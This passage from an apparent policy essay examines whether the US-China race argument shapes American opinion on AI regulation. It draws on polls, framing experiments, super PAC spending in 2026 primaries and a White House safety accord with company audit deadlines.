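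Another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, polled Republican voters in May. Kahn reports that 79 percent favored government testing of models before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Advocates' polls deserve some suspicion, but the Gallup result is consistent with these findings. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, 65 percent also said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

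The reported poll questions, like many of the speeches, present a choice between safety and the lead over China without specifying how much of that lead would be lost. A person who accepts slower development might be imagining a week's delay, and might change her mind if the delay were a year.

Many Americans also doubt that the United States is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. That share was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats, and 26 percent among adults under 30 and 56 percent among those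 65 and older. Someone who thinks China is ahead might be especially worried about rules that slow America down, or might think there is no lead to protect.

### Experiments on the framing

To learn whether mentioning China changes people's answers, researchers have to show the race framing to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with everyone else's. A poll that mentions China to every respondent can't measure the effect.

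The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes an experiment in which one group read a short news article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. A second group read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking, and a control group read no article. All respondents then rated two statements, one favoring more spending on military AI and the other favoring cooperation with China.

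Neither the article about staying ahead of China nor Hawking's appeal did much to change people's views. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military spending by 27 percent.

This is weak evidence that the race framing fails to persuade. Before the experiment began, every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was starting, so even the control group had seen a version of the framing, and the experiment measured only the effect of one more article. It also predates ChatGPT and asked about weapons and cooperation with China, not safety rules for American companies. Respondents' views on the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many of them saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

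A newer experiment covers regulation but not the rivalry between the United States and China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including those two, about possible AI regulations with varying features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

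A simple experiment would show whether people respond to a specific loss of lead time or to the slogan about beating China. It would ask three random groups from a large sample whether the government should review powerful models for 30 days before release. One group would get only the question, the second would also be told that the review could shorten America's lead over China by a month, and the third would instead be told only that America "must beat China".

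### Campaign money

Leading the Future is the best-funded effort to bring the argument into elections. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to WYSU (2026), its stated mission is to oppose policies that, among other things, "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as well as the people who support those policies. By late June 2026 it had raised more than $100 million and spent money in nearly 30 races (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

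One of its ads, run by an affiliated group called American Mission, used China without mentioning AI. It promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" who supported technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober told CNN that he wanted policies "that ensure America wins the global technology race", KION reports. Voters could not tell from the ad which AI rules its sponsors opposed or how those rules would help China. If an ad like that works, it shows that voters dislike China but doesn't show that they accept the argument against regulation.

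The super PAC Leading the Future has done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). That fits Pew's finding that Republicans care more about leading the world in AI. But the PAC chooses its races and can back candidates who would have won anyway, so its win record isn't a good measure of its influence.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City that ended on 23 June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who favored AI safety rules. Groups supporting him, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." According to Fortune (2026), Lasher had no large AI donor and, after winning, promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

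In July, Leading the Future still had $31 million available. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates so far weren't definitively winning or losing on AI alone. The money may matter more to people already in office. A lawmaker who saw what Bores went through might quietly drop a safety bill for fear of an $8 million advertising campaign, and might tell reporters that she was worried about China.

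### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 16 days after he rejected calls to slow AI, saying America had to stay ahead of China. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Zuckerberg, whose company had denied that he talked Trump out of the May order, spoke at the White House about several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the promises binding.

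The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date (all deadlines from Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

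These commitments advanced even though everyone involved had heard the argument about China and several had made it themselves. The commitments also do little to shorten the American lead. By Scott Alexander's method, outside audits would shorten a 93-day lead by less than a day. The published deadlines don't require any company to wait before releasing a model.

The same is nearly true of the June order, which can delay a release only if the developer agrees. A president who took the race seriously might well choose rules like these, since they add some safety without giving up time. But companies usually prefer voluntary promises to binding ones, and a president can announce promises without going to Congress, so the Accord might have looked the same if nobody had mentioned China. The Accord's weakest point, which has no obvious connection to the rivalry, is that it sets a deadline for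 companies to hire auditors but none for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline and release several models before anyone outside the company had reported on the first.
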